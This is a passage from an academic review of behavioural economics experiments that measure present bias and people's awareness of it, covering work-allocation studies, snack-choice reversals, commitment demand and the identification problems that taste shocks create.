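The size of the effect is far less certain. The 0.281 estimate has a standard error of 0.19, so the data are also compatible with a beta of 0.6. In the previous year's draft, *Temptation* (2024), the same experiment gave a beta of 0.581 under certainty and 1.009 with a 10% chance. Both drafts report more present bias under certainty, but they differ on whether there is any without it.

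It is also unclear whether complete certainty matters or whether better odds are enough. Beta was 0.336 when workers knew only the rate and 0.281 when they knew everything, and the difference is not significant. Reddinger did not design the experiment to separate the effect of knowing the rate from the effect of the odds.

If uncertainty weakens present bias, experiments that pay for one choice out of many will underestimate the bias. Balakrishnan and colleagues paid for one of 72 decisions, so their beta of about 0.91 in Nairobi might have been lower if each person had made a single decision that was sure to count. An experimenter can ask each person to divide work only once, but a single division at one rate doesn't show how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as the amount grows. Reddinger had to get this from the workers who faced all five rates, and used a power of 1.45. With a power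 of 1.2, the same fitted shift in work between Monday and Wednesday would imply a beta of 0.57 instead of 0.28.

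## Experiments that compare people's predictions with their later choices

Someone who plans to do 40 chores and then chooses to do 32 may or may not have expected the change. Freeman's method uses the dates on which people finish a task to infer what they expected. A more direct method is to ask people what they will choose, often with a small payment for a correct prediction, and then observe what they choose.

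### How a wage schedule yields beta and beta-hat

Suppose a worker can do as many tasks as they like next Monday for 20 cents each, paid at the end of the month. Today they choose 40 tasks. They also predict that they will choose 38 if the experimenter asks again on Monday. On Monday, they choose 32.

In the beta-delta model, the worker adds tasks until one more would be as unpleasant as its pay is valuable. Let w be the wage and c′(e) the unpleasantness of one more task after e tasks, measured in cents. If delta is 1, then

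chosen in advance: c′(40) = w

chosen on the day: c′(32) = βw

predicted: c′(38) = β̂w.

When people choose in advance, beta cancels because the work and the pay are both in the future. On Monday, only the pay is still in the future, so beta reduces its value and 20 cents feels like less. A delta below 1 would multiply all three wages by the same factor, because the work date and the payday don't change.

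These experiments offer several wages so that the experimenter can work out how much less a wage feels worth on the day of the work. Suppose a worker chooses 32 tasks on the day at 20 cents. If they would have chosen 32 tasks in advance at 16 cents, the 20 cents felt like 16, and beta is 16/20, or 0.8. If the worker had predicted choosing 38 tasks on the day at 20 cents, and would have chosen 38 in advance at 19 cents, beta-hat is 19/20, or 0.95. With enough wages, this method requires no assumption about how quickly the work becomes unpleasant. Real experiments offer only a few, so researchers fill the gaps by assuming that the unpleasantness follows a power function.

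The share of the bias that the worker foresees is

(1 − β̂)/(1 − β) = 0.05/0.20 = 25%.

### Little awareness of one's own bias

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates, and predicted their own later choices. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was set for any future date, which gave a beta of 0.83. The gap was similar at every delay, which gives some support to the beta-delta formula, in which beta applies only once, however long the delay.

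Augenblick and Rabin estimate from the predictions that people understood at most 24% of their present bias. By the measure above, that means a beta-hat of at least 0.96. Another version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* gives a range of 9–18% for this share, based on estimates for individuals.

People also chose 4–12% fewer tasks just after working than just before. Economists call this projection bias, because people seem to project their current tiredness onto a future day. Here it was sometimes as large as the present bias. An experimenter who asked for advance choices before a work session and same-day choices after one could therefore mistake tiredness for a low beta.

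### More awareness of other people's bias

Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, used a similar design to test whether people recognise present bias in others. Participants recruited through a Harvard laboratory logged in once a week for four weeks. The task was to watch characters appear on a screen for a minute and press a key at every asterisk. After a compulsory warm-up, participants chose how many extra rounds to do that day and in later sessions, from 0 to 70, at wages between 10 and 30 cents a round. A random draw then picked one of the choices for that day, which they had to carry out straight away. All the pay arrived as gift cards a week after the last session.

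Of the 364 people who agreed to take part, 198 finished. On average, they chose 30.0 rounds in advance and 26.5 on the day. Some participants predicted their own same-day choices, some predicted the average choices of the other participants, and some did both. Those who predicted their own choices showed almost no awareness that they would choose fewer rounds on the day. But those who predicted other people's choices expected a drop of about 1.4 rounds, a little under half the actual drop.

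In the published version, Fedyk (2025) estimates a beta of 0.82. Participants behaved as if they thought other people's beta was 0.87 and their own was 1.03. By the same measure as before, they foresaw about 72% of other people's bias and none of their own.

The layout of the questions may have contributed to this result. Participants saw the question about their own future choice next to the one asking how much work they wanted to do that day, so they may have entered the same number twice. However, they gave different answers to the two questions about other people, which also appeared side by side. The layout therefore probably doesn't fully explain the result, unless people care more about looking consistent themselves than about making others look consistent.

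Some misprediction may have little to do with beta. According to the published *Asymmetric Naïveté*, people who were more naive about themselves than about others also tended to be too optimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have, compared with others. Someone who wrongly expects a free afternoon will overpredict how much work they will do even if they know their beta exactly.

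Fedyk found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In an accounting class in San Francisco, 57 students had to pick a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by April 2. No two students could have the same company, so they had a reason to hurry. In January, students predicted on average that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would send it nine days before. They actually sent it seven days before, on average. The survey can't be used to estimate beta, because the students didn't choose between amounts of work on different dates, but it suggests that people predict others' delays better than their own.

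### Why later pay mixes up work and money

So far we have used the same beta for work and money. But in the Berkeley experiment, Augenblick and colleagues found much more present bias over work than over money. To let the two differ, we need a beta for work (βₑ, where e stands for effort), a beta for money (βₘ), and a beta-hat for each. We also need a number ψ that converts cents into units of unpleasantness, because the experimenter doesn't know how much a cent is worth to the worker.

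With a delta of 1 and all pay still to come, the worker's three answers now satisfy

chosen in advance: c′(e) = ψwβₘ/βₑ

chosen on the day: c′(e) = ψwβₘ

predicted: c′(e) = ψwβ̂ₘ.

Dividing the second equation by the first leaves βₑ, so the drop in work between the advance and same-day choices still measures present bias over work. But βₘ appears only multiplied by ψ, so a worker with a βₘ of 0.8 makes the same choices as one who has no present bias over money but values each cent 20% less.

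The prediction is a bigger problem because it doesn't depend on how much the worker expects to discount work. On the day, the work is immediate and only the pay is delayed, so the worker has to predict only how much they will discount the pay. The ratio of the third equation to the second is β̂ₘ/βₘ, and β̂ₑ doesn't appear in any of the equations. Augenblick and Rabin, like Fedyk, can estimate awareness of present bias over work only by assuming that present bias and awareness of it are the same for work as for money.

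If the two biases differ, the results of these experiments are hard to interpret. Someone who has no present bias over money (βₘ = 1) and knows it should predict their same-day work correctly, however naive they are about their present bias over work. They would instead fail to realise that next week they will again agree to too much work for the week after. Fedyk's participants overpredicted their same-day work, so either they had a present bias over money that they did not foresee, or they were wrong about something else, such as how busy they would be.

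### Paying everyone on the third day

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, separate the two biases by making the pay immediate for some choices. Their online experiment ran for three consecutive days, and they paid everyone on day 3, so the pay was immediate only for choices made that day.

Participants chose between 3 and 13 "jobs" at wages of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pence per job. The first job required one transcription task, the second two more, the third three more, and so on, so J jobs required J(J + 1)/2 tasks. Five jobs meant 15 tasks, and 13 meant 91. The increasing workload per job discouraged people from always choosing the minimum or maximum, which would have provided little information about their beta.

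On day 1, participants chose how many jobs to do on each of the three days. On day 2 they chose again for days 2 and 3, and on day 3 they chose again for that day. A random draw picked one of the choices for each day. On day 1, participants also predicted the choices they would make on day 2 for days 2 and 3. On day 2, they predicted the choice they would make on day 3.

Cerrone and colleagues assume that the unpleasantness of x tasks is x^(γ+1)/(γ + 1). One more task then adds x^γ, and one more job adds about J + ½ tasks. At the best choice, the pay for a little more work equals its unpleasantness:

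ψwδ^(3 − t)B = [J(J + 1)/2]^γ (J + ½).

Here t is the day of the work and B contains the betas. B includes βₘ if the decision comes before day 3, and B is divided by βₑ if the work comes after the day of the decision. For a prediction, the beta-hats replace the betas.

| Choice or prediction | B |
|---|---|
| Choice on day 1 or 2 for a later day | βₘ/βₑ |
| Choice on day 1 or 2 for the same day | βₘ |
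| Choice on day 3 for the same day | 1 |
| Day 1 prediction of the day 2 choice for day 2 | β̂ₘ |
| Day 1 prediction of the day 2 choice for day 3 | β̂ₘ/β̂ₑ |

Comparing rows gives all four values. Same-day choices on days 1 and 2 give βₑ when compared with choices for later days, and βₘ when compared with same-day choices on day 3. The two predictions made on day 1 differ only in whether the work would be immediate, so comparing them gives β̂ₑ. Comparing the prediction for day 2 with the choice on day 3 gives β̂ₘ.

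The main analysis covers 80 people. They chose about half a job more for a future day than for the same day, or 14% more tasks. The timing of the pay made almost no difference. Participants predicted a gap of about a third of a job, or 10% more tasks, so they seem to have foreseen much of the change.

### What happens if the two biases must be equal

Cerrone and colleagues also fitted their data under the assumption that the betas for work and money are equal.

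| Assumption | βₑ | β̂ₑ | βₘ | β̂ₘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal biases | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Separate biases | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Separate biases, delta fixed at 1 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

Assuming equal biases hardly changes the estimate of beta for work, but it makes participants look more aware of their present bias. Under this assumption, they seem to foresee about 90% of it (0.26/0.29). With separate biases, they foresee 67% of their bias over work, or 57% if delta is 1. The model with separate biases also fits significantly better (p < 0.01).

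Based on the equations, this seems to happen because a model that requires the biases to be equal can fit accurate predictions of same-day work only by putting beta-hat close to beta. Participants predicted their same-day work fairly accurately, since actual and perceived bias over money are both 0.95 in the separate model.

The last row again shows how much the estimates of beta depend on delta. Fixing delta at 1 hardly worsens the fit, but it raises βₑ from 0.70 to 0.79 and moves βₘ across 1. In all their specifications with separate biases, Cerrone and colleagues report a βₘ between 0.93 and 1.09, never significantly different from 1.

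| Experiment | Beta | Beta-hat |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Cerrone and colleagues, work | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Cerrone and colleagues, money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 |

The assumption of equal biases can't explain why the two earlier experiments found so little awareness, because the same assumption makes people look more aware in the three-day data. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to predict tomorrow's choice than next week's. They also had participants do the day's work between choosing and predicting, which made it harder to simply repeat the number they had chosen.

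### How strong is the evidence of awareness?

The difference between actual and predicted behaviour in the three-day experiment is not statistically significant. The actual gap between future and same-day work was 0.52 jobs (standard error 0.13), and the predicted gap was 0.33 (standard error 0.15). These results are good evidence that people foresaw some of their bias, but they are also compatible with people having foreseen all of it. The fitted model is even less informative because, with separate biases, the β̂ₑ of 0.80 is not significantly different from the βₑ of 0.70 or from 1. That estimate alone is therefore compatible with both full sophistication and full naivety.

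Excluding some participants may also have affected the estimates. Cerrone and colleagues recruited 138 people, of whom 108 provided complete data. They excluded seven who gave the same answer on every screen, then the 21 who most often violated three conditions that they consider necessary for rational choice. One condition is that people should not choose less work for a later day than for an earlier one. Someone with a βₑ above 1, or who likes to get work over with, would violate it. Removing the most frequent violators could therefore lower the average βₑ. Cerrone and colleagues had not preregistered these exclusions.

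The estimate for money has a different problem, because the pay on day 3 came in the evening, after the session. In Nairobi, present bias over money almost disappeared when payment was delayed by at least four hours. If participants didn't treat that evening's pay as immediate, βₘ applied on all three days and cancelled out, so the comparison would have given a value near 1 whatever the true βₘ was.

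The same comparison also assumes that day 3 was like days 1 and 2 in every other way. People may have become bored or faster at the task. The chance that a particular same-day choice would count also fell, from one in five on day 1 to one in 15 on day 3, because more choices applied to day 3. Reddinger found that people show more present bias when their choice is more likely to count. This effect could have reduced same-day work more on day 1 than on day 3 and made βₘ look lower.

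Cerrone and colleagues also estimated all four values for 77 individuals. About three-quarters correctly predicted the direction of their bias, whether present or future, in each domain. The correlation between βₑ and βₘ was 0.77, while the Berkeley experiment found almost none. However, the three-day design uses the same-day choices from days 1 and 2 to estimate both βₑ and βₘ, so if a participant happens to choose too many jobs on those days, both estimates rise. This random variation probably accounts for at least some of the correlation.

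### When a reward for accuracy becomes a commitment

Experimenters pay for accurate predictions so that participants take them seriously. But participants can make their own predictions come true. A sophisticated worker who wants to do 30 rounds next week, but expects to choose 26, could predict 30 so that the bonus gives them a reason to do 30. If the worker then does 30, the experimenter would see no change of plan and no sign that the worker expected one.

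Even a small bonus could have this effect. Suppose the worker's beta is 0.82, the wage is 20 cents a round, and the unpleasantness of each round rises in proportion to the number of rounds. If the worker would otherwise choose 26 rounds, doing the predicted 30 makes them worse off by only about 5 cents, because the wages for the extra four rounds make up for most of the unpleasantness. The smallest bonus in Fedyk's experiment, 10 cents, feels like about 8 cents when it is due later, so the worker would stick to the prediction.

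The bonuses seem to have mattered little. Fedyk randomly assigned half the participants no bonus and the rest bonuses ranging from 10 to 40 cents, and the results were similar across groups. She also cites Augenblick and Rabin's finding that the size of the bonus had little effect on predictions or choices. Perhaps people didn't remember their predictions, or were too naive to see any use in binding themselves.

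Cerrone and colleagues picked one of each participant's 15 predictions at random and paid 20 pence if it was within two jobs of the actual choice. Such a small reward makes commitment less attractive, but it also gives people little reason to predict carefully. The average gap participants were trying to predict was only half a job, so a completely naive participant would usually have earned the reward too. About 87% of predictions were close enough.

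### Why demand for commitment is a poor measure of awareness

The amount of commitment people want does not rise steadily with their awareness of their present bias. Economists have nonetheless often taken a willingness to commit as proof of sophistication, because naive people see no need to bind themselves.

Suppose a job is as unpleasant as losing $100 and pays $120 a week later. A person with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1 will want to do it when asked in advance, but on the day the $120 will feel like $60, so they will refuse. Someone offers them a contract with a $30 penalty for not doing the job, due at the same time as the pay. Under the contract, they will be $150 better off a week after the job if they do it than if they don't.

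If the person is naive, they expect to do the job anyway and have no reason to sign. If they are partially naive, with a beta-hat of 0.75, they expect the $120 to feel like $90, which is not enough to get them to do the job, and the $150 to feel like $112.50, which is enough, so they sign. If they are fully sophisticated, they refuse because they know that even the $150 will feel like only $75, so they would skip the job and pay the $30 penalty. Only the partially naive person wants this contract, and it hurts them because their true beta is 0.5, so they will skip the job and pay the penalty. A sophisticated person would want a penalty of at least $80.

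In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) found experimentally that making people more aware of their present bias can reduce their demand for commitment. Cerrone and colleagues cite this result as a reason to measure beta-hat directly.

A sophisticated person may also refuse a commitment to stay flexible in case they fall ill or have a busy day. Ericson and Laibson point out more generally that people can put a high priority on immediate pleasure without wanting commitment. Conversely, people may choose commitment by mistake, or because they find temptation tiring. Someone on a diet might pay to have the cake removed even though they are sure they wouldn't eat it.

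### Predictions with probabilities

An experimenter who asks people for a single prediction can mistake uncertainty for naivety.

Suppose a worker chooses 40 tasks in advance and thinks there is a 60% chance of choosing 40 again on the day and a 40% chance of choosing only 20. If they have to predict their choice with one number, they might reasonably give the most likely one, 40. If their beliefs are correct, workers like this will choose 32 on average. If the unpleasantness per task is proportional to the number of tasks, the experimenter would estimate a beta of 0.8 and a beta-hat of 1, and conclude that the workers were completely naive, even though they knew exactly how often they would choose fewer tasks.

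*Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, by Coutts and Toussaert, proposes an experiment that directly measures people's beliefs about their later choices. Participants choose how many screens of an online task to do in a week's time, from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, and choose again when the day comes. In the first session they also predict their second choice, then give the probability that they will choose each of the ten options. Accurate probabilities can earn them 20 pence. They can also pay a penny for each option they want to remove from a full menu or add to an empty one, which measures demand for commitment and for flexibility. Coutts and Toussaert plan to recruit 1,000 people and omit the belief questions for 300 of them, in case predicting one's behaviour changes it.

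In a pilot with 58 people, 59% chose the same amount of work both times, 28% chose less the second time and 14% chose more. When asked for a single prediction, 86% said they would make the same choice again, which by itself would suggest that most people were naive about these changes. But when asked for probabilities, only 24% were certain of what they would do. Taken together, their probabilities implied about as many changes in each direction as occurred.

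Still, this doesn't show that everyone foresaw their own behaviour, because half of those who reduced their work had assigned zero probability to the amount they later chose. The average amount of work fell only slightly, from 53.6 screens to 51.2, a drop that could be due to chance. The pilot therefore showed little present bias for people to foresee.

The pilot gives another reason to doubt that commitment measures awareness. About 36% of participants paid to remove at least one option, but they were no more uncertain about their future choice than the others. They often removed options they didn't expect to choose anyway. The beta-delta model can't explain this, because in that model removing an option is useful only if one would otherwise choose it. A dislike of resisting temptation could explain it. By contrast, 12% of the people who paid to add options were certain of their choice,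 compared with 34% of those who didn't.

Coutts and Toussaert also asked academic researchers to forecast 21 of the full study's results, including how many people would reverse their choices. The study's registry entry, last updated in September 2025, lists it as still in development and gives no results.

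## Reversals that changing tastes or new information can explain

Uncertainty about one's own later choices affects estimates of both beta and beta-hat. People who choose in advance don't know exactly how hungry, tired or busy they will be, and they find out some of this before they choose again. Economists call the resulting changes in preferences taste shocks. Taste shocks can push most revisions in the same direction instead of averaging out across people, so such a pattern doesn't prove that present bias is the cause.

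### Fruit next week, chocolate today

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive in a week, either an apple or a banana or something less healthy, such as crisps or a Snickers bar. A week later, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. Of the 99 who had chosen fruit in advance, about 70 switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. The share choosing fruit therefore fell from about half to less than a fifth.

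Present bias is an obvious explanation. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a healthy snack gives 25 units of utility when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy one gives 100 both times. With a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1, a person choosing in advance prefers the healthy snack, by 112.5 to 100. On the day, beta no longer reduces the utility from eating the snack, so the person prefers the unhealthy one, by 150 to 125.

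The experimenters approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and hunger also made people more likely to take an unhealthy snack. But people who made both choices at the same time of day switched too. Among those who had planned to have fruit, 82% of those who were hungry both times switched, and 62% of those who had just eaten both times did. Read and van Leeuwen argue that poor prediction of appetite can't explain these switches, because these people could have predicted what they would want from what they wanted when they first chose.

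This is a good argument about average appetite at a given time of day. But it doesn't rule out uncertainty about how a particular person will feel on a particular afternoon, and that uncertainty is enough to reproduce the results.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how. Suppose nobody has any present bias. On any given day, each person has an 80% chance of feeling normal, in which case they like the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit of utility. They have a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case they like the healthy snack better by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack, because its expected advantage is

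0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2.

Now suppose that 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and 62% do. When choosing in advance, everyone in the first group picks the healthy snack, as does the fifth of the second group who know they will be gorged, for a total of about 50% (38% + 12.4%). On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged take the healthy snack. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, even though everyone made the best choice they could with what they knew.

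The explanation works because choices show which snack a person prefers but not how strongly. But it requires the rare preference for fruit to be more than four times as strong as the usual preference for chocolate. The experiment cannot settle whether that is believable, so it remains a matter of judgement.

### What it would take to rule out time consistency

The snack example is a special case of a theorem. The theorem concerns a time-consistent person who knows how likely each possible state of the world is, but learns the actual state only after making the advance choice. If the states have probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on, and an option x has utility u₁(x) in the first state and u₂(x) in the second, then the person ranks options in advance by

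f₁u₁(x) + f₂u₂(x) + …

Later, they rank options by their utility in whichever state has occurred. Changing tastes or new information can explain the reversals if some set of utilities could produce both the advance ranking and all the later ones.

The main version of the theorem applies when later preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, one of them is best, and the others get worse the further they are from it in either direction. For example, someone who would ideally do 30 chores today likes 25 better than 20 and 35 better than 40. Preferences between two options are always single-peaked.

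A simple dominance violation occurs when a person ranks A above B in advance but later ranks B above A whatever happens. Strack and Taubinsky prove that if later preferences are strict and single-peaked, and the researcher knows the complete advance ranking, time-consistent expected utility can explain the choices if and only if they contain no simple dominance violation. The published version of their paper calls such a violation a sure direct preference reversal.

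Even if 99% of people who planned to have fruit switch to chocolate, the switch doesn't prove that they are time-inconsistent. If someone plans to do half their work in a given week, an experimenter can reject time consistency only if that person would always do less than half when the week came, or always more. A single possible state in which they would deviate in the other direction makes their choices compatible with time consistency, however unlikely that state is. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment whose data contain such a violation of time consistency.

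Half of the proof is easy. If B is better than A in every state, B must also be better on average, so a time-consistent person can't prefer A in advance.

For the other half, suppose option B is better than option A in 99% of cases. We can make A's advantage in the remaining 1% more than 99 times as large as B's advantage in the other cases. A then has the higher expected utility, but the later choices stay the same because they depend only on which option is better.

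With more than two options, the utilities have to produce the right ranking for every pair at once. Strack and Taubinsky begin with the option that the person ranked last in advance. If the person always prefers this option to some other option later, those two form a simple dominance violation. Otherwise, because preferences are single-peaked, they can lower the option's expected utility until it ranks last, as the advance ranking requires, without changing any later ranking or any other option's expected utility. The same step then works for the remaining options, until only two are left.

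Without single-peaked preferences, a contradiction can be harder to spot. In one example with six options, no pair reverses for certain, but in advance the person prefers an equal chance of options 2, 4 and 6 to an equal chance of options 1, 3 and 5, and later always has the opposite preference. The general test therefore has to compare lotteries as well as single options. If the experimenter sees only some of a person's comparisons, the contradiction can also be a cycle across several of them. For example, someone might always prefer 2 to 1 and 3 to 4 later, but prefer 1 to 3 and 4 to 2 in advance.

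The theorem assumes that the experimenter knows exactly how often the person would have each later ranking. In practice, experimenters usually observe only one or two revisions per person, and treat people who made the same advance choice as if they were the same person.

### One set of choices, two values of beta

Experiments in which people divide work between two dates provide more detail than a choice between two snacks. But even with the assumptions researchers usually add about how unpleasant the work is, the data don't determine beta.

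Suppose two people each have to divide 60 tasks between weeks 2 and 3. For both, delta is 1, and the unpleasantness of a week's work is the square of the number of tasks, times a multiplier that is higher in busy weeks. One person has no present bias and knows that week 2's multiplier will be 1, but doesn't yet know whether week 3's will be 0.5 or 1.5. The other has a beta of 0.75 and knows that week 3's multiplier will be 1, but doesn't yet know whether week 2's will be 0.5 or 1.5. The two values are equally likely, and both people find out in week 2.

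In week 2, the best division satisfies

tasks in week 2 / tasks in week 3 = β × (week 3's multiplier) / (week 2's multiplier).

In advance, beta cancels and each person uses the average multiplier, which is 1 for both weeks.

| Tasks in week 2 | No present bias, week 3 uncertain | Beta of 0.75, week 2 uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in advance | 30 | 30 |
| Chosen if the uncertain week is quiet | 20 | 36 |
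| Chosen if the uncertain week is busy | 36 | 20 |
| Average on the day | 28 | 28 |

Both people plan 30 tasks, then do 20 half the time and 36 the other half, so an experimenter who sees only their choices can't tell them apart.

The time-consistent person does less than planned on average because they put off ten tasks if week 3 turns out to be quiet but bring forward only six if it turns out to be busy. When the uncertainty is about week 2 instead, a person without present bias does more than planned on average. They would do 40 tasks in a quiet week 2 and 24 in a busy one, an average of 32, so it takes a beta of 0.75 to bring the average down to 28.

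Strack and Taubinsky work through a more realistic example, based loosely on the Berkeley experiment. A person plans to do 50% of the work in the earlier week, but when the week comes they do 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The unpleasantness of doing a share x of the work is xᵞ. The usual way to estimate beta is then

ln β = (γ − 1)m,

where m is the average of ln[x/(1 − x)], which is about −0.2 here. If γ is 2, beta is 0.82. If γ is 3, beta is 0.67, because when extra work becomes unpleasant more quickly, it takes a stronger present bias to make someone move the same amount.

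This equation gives the right answer if the surprises about the two weeks are independent and equally large, and the person learns about both before choosing again. Other assumptions add or subtract a term that depends on how much people's revised choices vary. If the only surprise is about the later week, for instance, the formula in Strack and Taubinsky's appendix is

ln β = (γ − 1)m + ½(γ − 1)²v,

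where v is the variance of ln[x/(1 − x)], about 0.25 here. If the only surprise is about the earlier week, the last term is subtracted instead. The table shows several possibilities, all of which fit the choices perfectly.

| What the person learns before choosing again | Beta if γ is 2 | Beta if γ is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How costly both weeks are, with independent and equally large surprises | 0.82 | 0.67 |
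| Only how costly the later week will be | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only how costly the earlier week is | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How costly the earlier week is, when a 10% surprise predicts about 15% for the later week | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| How costly the earlier week is, when a 10% surprise predicts about 5% for the later week | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The range from 0.15 to 8.17 probably overstates the problem. By the formulas in the appendix, both extremes require surprises so large that a typical one multiplies or divides the unpleasantness of the work by more than seven. The values of γ are also high. Augenblick and colleagues estimated a γ of 1.59 in the experiment. With that value, the same formulas give betas between 0.78 and 1.10, while the usual method gives 0.89. This range is much narrower, but it still includes both clear present bias and none.

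### Expected changes in taste and delta

A taste shock is by definition a surprise. A change in tastes that people anticipate causes a different problem, because it affects their choices in exactly the same way as the discount factor delta.

Suppose someone has a weekly delta of 0.9 and finds work equally unpleasant in weeks 2 and 3. Seen from week 1, a task in week 3 counts 10% less than a task in week 2. Someone else has a delta of 1 but will be on holiday in week 3 and expects each task to be 10% less unpleasant then. Both plan the same division of tasks between the two weeks. If they have the same beta, they also revise it in the same way in week 2, because the factor of 0.9 still applies. In the model, delta and the later week's multiplier appear only as a product, so choices between these weeks cannot identify them separately. Strack and Taubinsky can therefore set delta to 1 without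 loss of generality.

Expected changes therefore cancel out of the estimate of beta, just as delta does. Surprises affect only the revision, so nothing cancels them.

### Putting a price on each choice

Experimenters can get around the problem by measuring how strong people's preferences are. Suppose that in the snack experiment they had also asked how much money, payable much later, people would give up to get their preferred snack. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, a person would pay $1 for the healthy snack in advance. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, they value the healthy snack on the day at

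0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20

more than the unhealthy one. A time-consistent person would have offered 20 cents in advance, so this person is time-inconsistent, even though they sometimes prefer each snack.

The same method gives a value for beta when applied to the prices people ask for work. Suppose someone asks for $8, payable next month, to do an hour of work next week. On the day, they are equally likely to be rested and ask for $6 or to be tired and ask for $14. As in the wage experiments, beta affects only the price on the day, which is on average 1/β times the advance price. The average price on the day is $10, so beta is 8/10, or 0.8.

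Averaging the betas instead of the prices would hide most of the bias, because the betas for the two states are 8/6 and 8/14, which average 0.95. Researchers who estimate a beta for each participant and report the mean can make this mistake even with an ideal experiment.

The method works if the value of the money simply adds to the value of the snack or the work, if the researcher knows how utility depends on the amount of money, and, most importantly, if an extra dollar is worth the same to the person in every state. Small sums in the distant future are a good choice because people are unlikely to learn anything in a week that changes how useful $5 will be next year. Something other than money can also serve as the measure. For example, if the later work in a two-date experiment were due in a year instead of a week, people would probably learn little about how unpleasant it would be, and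 the experimenter could identify beta from how they divided their time.

Strack and Taubinsky think Augenblick and Rabin's experiment and Fedyk's plausibly meet these conditions, because people in both chose how much to work for small payments that came later. The three-day experiment by Cerrone and colleagues probably does too, since a few pence are unlikely to become more valuable between Monday and Wednesday. The original snack study does not, because it didn't measure how much more people liked one snack than the other. The Berkeley experiment and Reddinger's don't either, because people divided work between two nearby weeks and could learn something new about either week. Choices between two payments could qualify if people's need for cash never changed, but many of Halevy's students seem to have been short of money in one session and not the other.

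Even the experiments with wages work only if participants' surprises are independent. If a heatwave makes the work harder for everyone on the same day, the average asking price will rise no matter how many people take part. The method also can't distinguish present bias from the kind of optimism that Fedyk found, which makes people ask for too little in advance and so lowers the estimate of beta.

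If an extra unit of the yardstick can change in value, the data only set-identify beta. Strack and Taubinsky show that if taste shocks multiply the cost or benefit at each date, the true beta can be anywhere between the lowest and highest values the experimenter would calculate by treating the entire revision in each state as present bias. In the example with 60 tasks, doing 20 now and 40 later gives a calculated beta of 20/40, or 0.5, and doing 36 now and 24 later gives 1.5, so the true value could be anywhere between the two. For the Berkeley experiment, Strack and Taubinsky get a range from 0.66 to 1.12 after leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of individual estimates.

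### How much do people's circumstances change?

If people faced no surprises, their revisions would depend only on their own beta, and someone who put off a lot of work once should do so again. The Berkeley students divided work in two three-week blocks, so Strack and Taubinsky could compare each student's beta across the two. The correlation was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.15). In a food-delivery experiment that they also discuss, the corresponding correlations were between 0.2 and 0.33.

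Careless answers don't seem to be the main reason for the low correlation at Berkeley. The students' plans and revised choices had correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in the two blocks, so the students were not choosing at random.

Strack and Taubinsky square the upper limit of 0.15 on the correlation and conclude that stable differences in time preference explain at most about 2% of the variation in revisions. This seems too low, because if each estimate is the sum of a stable trait and an independent surprise, the trait's share of the variation equals the correlation, so the limit is 15%. Either way, most of the variation comes from something else. But a low correlation shows only that the students did not differ much in their lasting present bias. They could all have had a beta of 0.89 and still revised their plans differently in each block because of other events in their lives.

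### Why commitment data do not settle it

Offering commitment may not separate the two explanations, because present-biased people may refuse it to stay flexible. For either of the two people who divide 60 tasks, committing to 30 tasks each week gives an expected unpleasantness of 1,800. If they can choose again in week 2, the expected unpleasantness is 1,680 for the time-consistent person and 1,712 for the person with a beta of 0.75. The present-biased person therefore refuses the commitment even if they know their beta exactly. They know they will put off a little too much work, but this adds less unpleasantness than being unable to respond to a busy week would.

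Strack and Taubinsky split the Berkeley students by whether they chose commitment, again leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates. Beta in the first block could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.11 for students who chose commitment and from 0.73 to 1.13 for those who didn't, so both groups could have strong present bias, or neither could have any.

The commitment data are still informative. Students who later chose commitment had an average estimated beta of 0.86 in the first block, compared with 0.96 for the others, and the gap was about as large in the second block. Surprises unrelated to a student's character wouldn't produce this pattern, so Strack and Taubinsky accept it as evidence that people differ somewhat in their time preferences, but the pattern doesn't determine how large anyone's beta is.

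### Discount factors that vary at random

Surprises can be about patience itself, as well as snacks or work. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model a person who has no beta but draws a new discount factor every period, and learns it only when the period begins.

In their example, the discount factor is 0.4 with a probability of three quarters and 0.9 with a probability of one quarter. A person can have 50 units of utility now or 100 in the next period. When the discount factor is 0.4, the 100 is worth 40 now, so they take the 50. When it is 0.9, the 100 is worth 90, so they wait. But if both rewards are at least one period away, the person doesn't know which discount factor will apply between them and uses the average, 0.525. The 100 is then worth 52.5 at the date of the earlier reward, so they always choose to wait. Someone who makes this choice in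 advance and gets to choose again when the earlier reward is due will therefore switch to the smaller reward three quarters of the time.

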